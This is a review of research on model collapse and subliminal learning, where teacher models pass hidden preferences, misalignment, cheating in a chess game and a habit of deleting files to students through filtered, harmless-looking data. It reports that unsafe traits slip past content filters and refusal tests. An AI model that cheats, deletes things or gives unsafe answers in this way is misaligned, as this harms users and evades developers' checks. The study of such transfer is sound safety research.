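*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) traces collapse to three sources of error that build up over generations. A finite sample misses rare content, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

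Sampling alone can eliminate an uncommon kind of answer. If 1 percent of a model's answers use an unusual method and a developer samples 100 answers, the chance that none of them uses it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on those 100 answers would have no example of the method to learn from. In an idealised loop where each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's answers, such losses continue until one kind of answer remains. Each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so a mix of 90 percent long answers and 10 percent short ones would end up all long nine times in ten, and all short otherwise.

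Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, calculated how error grows in a much simpler case, linear regression. The true relationship is

$$y = x \cdot w + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a list of $k$ input numbers, $w$ contains the weights that the model has to learn, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w$ from $T$ real examples. It then produces new values of $y$ for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those. Let $E_n$ be the average squared error of the $n$th model on new inputs, leaving out the noise that no model could predict.

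If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 k}{T-k-1}\, n$$

If each model instead learns from all the data so far, including the original examples, the error is

$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 k}{T-k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 k}{T-k-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and that $T$ is at least $k+2$. The fraction at the front is the error of the first model, which learned from real data alone. Under replacement, every generation adds that same amount of error. Under accumulation, generation $i$ contributes $1/i$ of the data, so its noise shifts the estimate by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error.

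Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a developer who discards the old data but makes each new synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The table compares the three cases after ten generations, counting the first model as generation one. The example uses $\sigma^2 = 1$, $k = 10$ and $T = 111$, which makes the first model's error 0.1.

| Training data | Error after ten generations, as a multiple of the first model's | Error in the example | In the long run |
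|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 10 | 1.0 | Grows steadily without limit |
| Newest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | About 2.93 | About 0.29 | Grows slowly without limit |
| All data so far | About 1.55 | About 0.155 | Never exceeds 1.645 times the first model's error |

More synthetic data therefore slows the growth of error, but in this model only keeping the earlier data, including the real examples, stops it.

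Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Replacement raised the error over the generations, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic.) In a model that generates images of faces, however, accumulation only slowed the rise in error. The faces still differed in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

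Accumulating data is closer to actual practice than replacing it, at least in pretraining. Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 15 trillion in three versions, so developers presumably add to old text more than they discard it. Post-training mixes the two. Developers often merge old datasets into new ones, as in the Tülu 3 mixture, but they also replace part of the data by keeping old questions and having a stronger model write new answers. However, a stronger teacher, an answer check or new human work also adds information that the previous model didn't have. Neither formula accounts for this, so the replacement formula is probably too pessimistic for most post-training.

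Xie and Hu, who review studies from 2023 to 2025, are more pessimistic. They report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models can amplify it. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count bounded error as collapse. But in their regression, ten generations of accumulation leave the error 55 percent higher than the first model's, which other researchers might well call collapse.

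A low sampling "temperature" makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, which removes rare content before the next model trains on the output. In the tests on children's stories, replacement did more damage at a low temperature.

Xie and Hu also describe a task-specific limit on how much synthetic data a repeated training loop can tolerate. They recommend 30 to 50 percent for models that follow instructions and at most 10 percent for medical, legal or financial reasoning, but they don't tie these figures to particular experiments. OpenThoughts3 would exceed either limit because a model wrote all of its solutions. However, the limits apply to repeated loops and have little bearing on ordinary distillation, in which a student model learns once from a strong teacher.

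### The shared-start argument

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model's preference for owls can pass to a student model through lists of numbers. Loss of variety can't explain this effect, but they offered a mathematical argument for the case in which teacher and student start as the same model.

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that the teacher and student both start from. The teacher acquires a trait, which moves its parameters by a small step $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$. The student is still at $\theta_0$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that shows how much each number in the model's output changes when each parameter changes slightly.

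1. On this input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately $Jd$.
2. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. With learning rate $\eta$, that step is approximately $\eta J^\top J d$.
3. The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's step is

$$d^\top(\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, to this approximation the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or, if $Jd$ is zero, doesn't move at all. The derivation doesn't depend on what the input is about.

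A model with two parameters and one output is enough to show this. Let $J = (1, 1)$, $d = (0.3, -0.1)$ and $\eta = 1$. The outputs differ by $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so the student's step is $(0.2, 0.2)$. Its inner product with $d$ is

$$0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

The student's second parameter rose although the teacher's fell, so the student hasn't simply copied the teacher. But overall, the two models' steps point in broadly the same direction.

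Language models produce probabilities, and developers don't usually train them on squared differences. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the corresponding step as $J^\top H J d$, where the extra matrix $H$ depends on the probabilities and can't make the inner product negative. If the student sees only tokens sampled from the teacher's probabilities, the result holds on average but not for every sample.

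Extending this result from parameters to behaviour requires assuming that the teacher acquired its trait in a single small training step. In that case, $d$ is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so any small student step with a positive inner product with $d$ also strengthens the trait slightly.

### What the argument leaves open

The derivation gives the sign of the effect but not its size. If $d$ were $(0.3, -0.29)$, the teacher would have moved further than before, but the inner product would fall from 0.04 to 0.0001, because the two changes nearly cancel in the output. With $d = (0.3, -0.3)$ they cancel completely, and the student learns nothing about the trait from this input. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) calls such changes invisible to first order. How much of a trait is visible depends on the model and on the outputs the student imitates, so the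 argument can't predict how strongly lists of numbers will carry a given trait.

It also covers only one step, while real training takes many. After the first step, the student is no longer at $\theta_0$, and $J$ has changed. The teacher usually took many steps too, so $d$ may no longer be the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the analysis by splitting each later update into one part that favours the trait and two that can favour or oppose it. They argue that the last two parts average out over time, but they assume without proof that these parts behave like random noise.

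Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student's updates favoured the trait on about 78 percent of steps, but only slightly. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When the researchers removed the part of each update that favoured the trait, the student no longer acquired it. Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks weakened once the teacher was very far from the shared start, as expected if the approximation had broken down.

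The argument neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between models with different starting points. The difference between their outputs reflects everything that distinguishes the two models, and each has its own $J$, so the inner product can be positive, negative or zero. Madl reports that a preference for a single word can pass between language models without a shared starting point, because separately trained models develop similar relations between words.

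Another exception involves selecting data instead of generating it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for selecting existing preference records that agree with a teacher instructed to have some trait. The selected records can affect students from other model families. The derivation doesn't apply here because the student isn't imitating the teacher's outputs.

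### Which tokens carry the trait

The shared-start argument doesn't identify which parts of a training text carry the trait. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model links certain numbers to certain animals. A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its internal state with a fixed vector for that token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the state has only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors can't all be linearly independent.

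In two dimensions, for example, let the vector for "owl" be $(1, 0)$ and the vector for "087" be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving the state by $(1, 0)$ to favour "owl" raises the score of "owl" by 1 and the score of "087" by 0.6. Moving it by $(0.6, 0.8)$ to favour "087" also raises the score of "owl" by 0.6. A teacher that favours "owl" would therefore write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to answer "owl".

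Zur and colleagues found that just telling a model to love the number 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1 percent into its five most likely answers for a favourite animal. To test whether rare tokens were responsible for transfer, they also prevented a teacher model from using any token with a probability below 5 percent. The rate of successful transfer for owls fell from 60 percent to about 28 percent, so rare linked tokens can explain at most part of the transfer.

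Schrodi and colleagues (2025) proposed a different carrier, divergence tokens, which are the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. After "412, 5", an owl-loving teacher might write "3" and a cat-loving one "8", but both would put a comma after the number. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports their finding that leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removes the transfer, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds that training on these tokens alone preserves it. In the latter paper's own measurements of sequences from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens accounted for about 67 percent of the total difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts.

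This fits the shared-start derivation quite well. Where a trait makes no difference to the teacher's output, $Jd$ is zero and training doesn't move the student towards the trait. The fit isn't exact, since two teachers can produce the same token with slightly different probabilities.

The two token-level accounts differ partly in what they explain. Zur and colleagues try to explain why a number would be connected to an owl, while Schrodi and colleagues identify the token positions that matter for transfer. A linked token could also be a divergence token. But Schrodi and colleagues found transfer even when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, so rare tokens aren't necessary for it. They concluded that linked tokens aren't necessary either.

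There is also some doubt about what a link between tokens is. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, points out that two tokens can have similar vectors without the model using that similarity to choose its answer. In Llama 3.1, the similarity between the vectors for an animal and a number predicted the effect of prompting less well at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion (average correlations of 0.108 and 0.188). This weakens the case for linked tokens in large models, but it doesn't settle how traits pass during fine-tuning, because the test involved prompts rather than training.

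Other researchers look inside the model for what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal state. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the data eliminated nearly all transfer, and adding it to an unbiased model was enough to produce some transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the connection between trait and numbers is essentially an accident of the weights, which the student can decode only because it has the same weights. Transfer became stronger when they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, whereas they had expected noise to weaken a meaningful connection. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method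 that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

Madl considers the different accounts of what carries a trait between models compatible, because the carrier can vary with the trait and the training set-up. If so, a safeguard that works against one carrier may fail against another. For example, choosing a student model with a different starting point from the teacher's should block a trait that depends on shared weights, but not a preference that passes through word relations common to both models.

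## Experiments on traits passing through unrelated data

Most experiments on subliminal learning give the teacher model a harmless preference, such as a love of owls, because a one-word question is enough to measure it. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers give a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
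2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Given "192, 437, 362, 144, 711", it might write "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, often 10,000 of them. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, many times each, and count the answers that name the owl.

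The researchers also train a control student on numbers generated by the same model without the preference. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the preference from the effect of training on number lists in general.

Cloud and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2025 and later published their study in *Nature*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students in that study chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Preferences also passed through computer code and worked mathematics problems. In a more worrying version, teachers that had learned to behave badly across many subjects (misalignment) passed this on to their students through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

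### Preferences in paraphrased sentences

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's preference for an animal could pass to another model through ordinary sentences whose meaning the teacher did not choose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on topics such as how microscopes work, and GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, paraphrased them. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words connected with the animal, then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. In a second version, the original sentences disparaged the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies.

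| Teacher's favourite | Rise over control, unrelated sentences | Rise over control, disparaging sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result for disparaging sentences. The control student, which trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults, named dolphins in 31.8 percent of its answers before training and 34.4 percent after, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found little evidence that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened the insults. They read the paraphrases that a second judge model flagged as suspicious and found softened or reversed meanings in only 0.3 percent of the dolphin sample. Nobody checked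 all the paraphrases by hand, so subtler differences in tone could remain.

The ranking of the animals is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from 10,000 answers, but apparently from only one student per condition, so the significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs. Nief and colleagues found in their own experiments that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data strongly affected the result. A new set of paraphrases might therefore produce a clearer effect for owls or a weaker one for eagles.

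### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of how most of these experiments fine-tune the student. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product it adds to the original:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ helps set the size of the change.

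The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per animal. As the rank rose, the effect grew and then shrank, forming an inverted U. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. These are the rates for students of a wolf-loving teacher:

| LoRA rank | Tested with the system prompt used in training | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
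| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The researchers also found no effect in Llama 3.1. A preference for dolphins, which had passed most strongly in GPT-4.1 nano, didn't pass in Qwen at any rank.

The system prompt mattered because the student had linked its new preference to text present throughout its training. Qwen's default prompt includes the name "Qwen", and switching on the LoRA add-on only at that name restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. When the researchers trained a rank-8 student under a prompt that gave its name as ChatGPT, it named the wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9 percent under the Qwen prompt. A developer who tests a model under one system prompt and releases it with another could therefore miss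 a trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* independently reports that preferences transferred only under low-rank training. Both teams used 10,000 examples, and the main reply to their findings shows that this was too few to rule out transfer under full fine-tuning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, first reproduced the inverted U by using one learning rate for every rank, as Nief and colleagues had. In this set-up $\alpha$ equals $r$, and low ranks then need a larger learning rate, so at the shared rate they barely changed. When the team tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning also worked once there was much more data:

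| Trait | Student | Different number lists | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | LoRA, rank 8 | 10,000 | 62% |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 128 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | 10,000 | 78% |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | 87% |
| Cat | Full fine-tuning | 25,800 | 3% |
| Owl | LoRA, rank 128 | 250,000 | 92% |
| Owl | Full fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | 86% |

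Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student with little data can memorise individual lists. A low rank, a penalty or a larger dataset makes memorising harder, so the student is more likely to learn one simple change that fits all the lists, which may be a love of cats. Developers normally use these restrictions to limit how far fine-tuning alters a model, so they might have expected the restrictions to prevent the transfer.

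The percentages are closer to a worst case than to typical training, because the team reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in a student that still wrote coherently. Developers more often choose the rate at which a student best predicts examples it hasn't seen. With that choice, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to the student, most strongly at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank.

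Other tests also found transfer under full fine-tuning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it in a model with only 160 million parameters. Feng and colleagues found that 10,000 lists were enough for transfer if the teacher's preference came from a vector added to its internal state rather than a system prompt.

The result for Llama 3.1 hasn't held up either. When Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists per animal and tuned the training settings for the model, their Llama students named the target animal in almost 100 percent of answers. LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, contrary to the title of Nief and colleagues' paper. But Nief and colleagues were right that ordinary changes in training or testing can make the effect vanish.

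### The effect of more data

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether more data also makes the transferred preference more specific. The researchers tested 16 animals and 16 plants, and counted how often the teacher's favourite gained more than every alternative on a fixed list. The count rose from 2 to 14 for animals as the data grew from 1,000 to 40,000 examples, and from 2 to 11 for plants between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With small datasets, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that favoured lions.

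Dong and colleagues found that the preference became stronger as the number of unique lists rose, even though they kept the total at 60,000 training rows. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that, at high ranks, students trained on the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times favoured cats less than students trained on 25,800 lists twice.

A developer who checks a small sample before buying or generating the full dataset could therefore be falsely reassured. Real datasets can be large enough for this to matter even under full fine-tuning. OpenThoughts3, for example, has 1.2 million worked solutions, though nobody has shown that they carry a hidden preference.

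Much less text is enough to transfer a trait if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher rates it. A few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

### When a related trait passes instead

Testing a student only for the teacher's exact preference can miss a closely related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the probability a student assigned to each of 30 animals, colours or cities. They tested 30 teachers in each of 30 combinations of models, data and training methods, for 900 cases in all. They used five models, including Llama 3.1.

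In 678 cases (75.3 percent), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite. In 508 cases (56.4 percent), an answer from the same group as the favourite did. For example, students of a teacher that favoured emerald could shift more towards green than towards emerald. The teacher's exact favourite gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in 30 if all 30 answers had an equal chance.

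In one case, where the teacher model had a preference for vermilion, Zhao and Zhong report average gains in log-probability of 10.89 for red and 0.16 for vermilion. A gain of $g$ means that training multiplied the answer's typical probability by $e^g$, which is about 54,000 for red and 1.17 for vermilion. Someone who tested only for vermilion would therefore have found almost no effect.

The teacher's attitude can also get lost. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, researchers trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named cats in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The students seem to have picked up the topic of cats more than the teacher's feeling about them. For crimson, the teacher's attitude made a clear difference. Students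 of a crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite colour in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of a crimson-hating teacher.

Nief and colleagues note a further problem with string matching, which is that students of a wolf-loving teacher often answered "wolverine", and a program may or may not count that as a wolf. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered a question about their favourite animal with "Qwen" but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story. They recommend testing with everyday requests too.

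### Noise and different starting weights

Hadley and Gultepe's main evidence that the link between a preference and certain numbers is accidental comes from an experiment in which they added noise to the models' weights. The noise in each altered matrix was 10 percent of the matrix's normal variation for Gemma 2B and 15 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. With the noise, the change in animal preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. However, the noise could also have made the models easier to change, and the researchers accept that accidental links may not be the whole explanation.

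Hadley and Gultepe compare the teacher to a random network, in which similar preferences have no particular reason to produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results don't fit this comparison well. In 12 experiments with Qwen, they compared how each preference changed the teacher's probabilities for numbers or other tokens. The more similar the changes were for two preferences, the more one tended to strengthen the other in a student (correlations of 0.28 to 0.72). A teacher may link owls to a particular number by accident, but related preferences apparently still change its probabilities in similar ways.

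An accidental link should be most useful to a student with the same weights, as the shared-start argument also suggests. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models that differed in known ways. For each pair, they counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
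|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was usually very weak between models with different starting weights. But a few students gained far more than the median, including one that gained 61.1 points even though its starting weights and data order both differed from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, Qwen students named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of their answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Dong and colleagues also reported transfer between model families, even though the datasets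 were filtered.

Choosing a student model from a different family than the teacher therefore reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it. A company that trains a new model on the outputs of its own earlier model is less protected if both started from the same weights.

### From animal preferences to serious flaws

Animal preferences are convenient for studying how traits transfer, because researchers can repeat the test cheaply and nobody is harmed if one transfers. These experiments have already shown that a dataset can change a student model's behaviour even when it contains nothing a reader would object to, a conclusion that doesn't depend on whether the trait is dangerous.

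The size of the effect is harder to generalize, since it is difficult to predict even from one animal to the next. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that a preference tended to pass if adding a single direction to the model's internal state could also produce it (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals in Qwen). By this measure, preferences for rabbits and frogs should not pass, and in that study they didn't. Feng and colleagues later transferred both strongly in the same model by using rank 1 and a higher learning rate, so a failed transfer may only mean that the researchers used the wrong settings.

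In one of several direct tests of more serious traits, Dong and colleagues gave a teacher model a system prompt to be evil and kept only the number lists it produced. Judge models rated 2.0 percent of the control student's answers as unsafe, compared with 33.7 percent for a student trained on 40,000 lists. Human judges found a similar increase, from 3.3 to 38.0 percent. Yet the students were about as likely as before to begin their answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the change.

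Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether abilities and cheating can pass through unrelated data. A teacher that had learned to count letters passed on part of this skill through answers to unrelated questions, raising the student's accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 percent. An entirely new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, passed only partly, and only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In a computer chess game that a model could win only by cheating, students trained on a cheating teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

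These results show that more than trivial tastes can pass through unrelated data, but they also suggest that complicated traits pass less completely. When Feng and colleagues repeated the letter-counting experiment with another model, full fine-tuning transferred only about half as much of the skill as LoRA did. They also tested a habit that appeared only under a certain condition, and it didn't pass at all under full fine-tuning. Such habits matter for safety because a model can behave well except in particular situations. But the team tested only one, with about 91,000 examples, and preferences needed far more data than that to pass under full fine-tuning.

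The teachers in these experiments also had unusually strong traits. The animal prompts typically tell the teacher to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal", and the chess teacher tried to cheat in every game. A flaw that a developer hasn't noticed would probably appear less often and leave a weaker trace in the data. Real datasets also mix the work of several models, and Dong and colleagues found that even two preferences in one teacher can compete, with the second appearing clearly only as the data grows. Developers can't learn from experiments on animal preferences how often an accidental flaw would pass to a student under these conditions. To measure that, researchers need teachers with realistic flaws and data from the tasks that models actually perform.

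## Experiments on flaws passing through ordinary training data

Developers train models on worked answers, conversations and records of agents carrying out tasks, and rarely on lists of numbers. A teacher model's flaws may be visible or hidden in such data. Researchers have tested both cases, usually by giving the teacher a flaw on purpose so that they know what to look for in the student.

### From copied style to better answers

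In 2023 the main doubt about distillation was whether student models learned enough from it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than before on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, which probably hid factual mistakes from the crowd workers. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about Wikipedia facts brought students close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question.

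Test scores did rise for later students that learned from longer answers showing the teacher's reasoning, such as the models DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a larger model's worked answers to questions in science, engineering and mathematics. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 36.5 to 54.8 percent in those subjects and from 38.5 to 55.3 percent in subjects the training data didn't cover. The student therefore probably learned more about how to work through a question and present an answer than it learned new facts. Granite-4.1-8B, which already scored 60.2 percent, gained only about two points. Students do readily copy form, as Gudibande and colleagues said, and copying a form that includes reasoning can make them more accurate.

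### An attitude to harm in correct science answers

Tang and Yen mainly wanted to know whether such answers also pass on a teacher's attitude to harm. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 one-line scenarios. For the scenario "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", the harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

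Both versions did about as well as the original on knowledge tests and refused harmful requests about as often. They differed on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, faster delivery routes bring a 5 percent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original model made the safe choice in 50.6 percent of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3 percent and the harm-accepting version in 24.9 percent.

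The teachers then answered the same science questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer from each teacher. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The students were three smaller models with different starting weights, and the control students learned from the original Qwen3-32B. The table shows how often each student made the safe choice:

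| Student | Before distillation | After the original teacher | After the harm-accepting teacher | After the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

In all three cases, students of the harm-avoiding teacher made the safe choice more often than those of the harm-accepting teacher. When Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen and Granite students with two more random seeds, the gap stayed between 17 and 28 points.

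A developer could easily miss this effect. Ministral and Granite made the safe choice slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than they had before any distillation, so a test before and after training would have shown no harm. The loss appears only in comparison with a student of the original teacher, which a developer with only one teacher wouldn't have. Refusal tests wouldn't have helped either, because they showed no consistent difference between the students.

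The effect was weaker with a second set of teachers, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap was about 14 points for the Qwen student, 6 for Ministral and close to zero for Granite, and Tang and Yen don't know why.

Part of the attitude passed through divergence tokens, the tokens where the two teachers' choices differed. These made up about 2 percent of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss cut the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens made little difference. In number lists, leaving out divergence tokens had removed most of the transfer. Worked answers seem to carry a trait in more places, and the gap remained when another model paraphrased them.

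Later safety training helped some students more than others. Tang and Yen gave students of the original and harm-accepting teachers the same preference training on safety data. The gap between the two groups of students narrowed from about 17 to 7 points for Granite, but only from about 15 to 13 for Qwen. After this training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher made the safe choice 65.5 percent of the time, well above any Granite student in the table. For Granite, then, the safety training mattered more than the choice of teacher.

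The study's main weakness is that the harm-accepting attitude was strong and deliberate. It is also uncertain how well choices in written scenarios predict an agent's actions. In a test with software tools, students of the harm-accepting teacher more often used a forbidden tool when its name made the harm obvious, but the results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

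### Agents that inherited a habit of deleting

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks for which deleting something was the right response. This teacher model then wrote 400 short agent plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

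The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks. For example, it could delete a suspicious file, archive it or flag it for review. In the structured setting, the student only had to write a plan. In the multi-turn setting, it could look up information first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

One kind of control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

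| Model | Destructive first action, structured | Destructive first action, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the structured setting, the student's rate was 34.3 points above the original model's. Some of that rise did not come from the teacher's habit, since the random-task control also rose by 15.2 points. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that learns to act at once will sometimes delete things. When the agents could investigate first, the controls stayed close to the original model, but the student of the deleting teacher was still 20.0 points above the matched control, which is the better estimate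 of the habit's effect.

Neither figure is precise. In the structured setting, the three training seeds gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent, so one student barely acquired the habit and another used it in most tasks. The training sets were also small, because the filter left an average of only 145 plans.

The filter may have helped to pass on the habit. It removed 39 to 84 percent of the deleting teacher's plans, including every plan for some tasks, but almost none of the controls'. The student's data therefore lacked some tasks that the controls' data included, which nobody could see by reading the remaining plans one at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also transferred in 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, where the filter kept most of the data. When a judge model checked the 1,200 plans left after filtering for signs of destruction, it removed one,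 and the transfer didn't decrease.

Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what in the training data passed the habit to the student. The visible actions in the student's data were milder than those in the matched control's, so copying them should have made the student more careful.

When a task explicitly forbade deletion, students nearly always obeyed. Another student was trained to pick up a different habit, giving everyone full access to a file. On TerminalBench, a more realistic test in a working command line, it did this in 2 of 26 tasks, too few to distinguish from chance. The study gives little evidence of transfer between model families. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher deleted first more often than the original Qwen, by 9.3 points, but this was a smaller rise than in Llama's random-task control.

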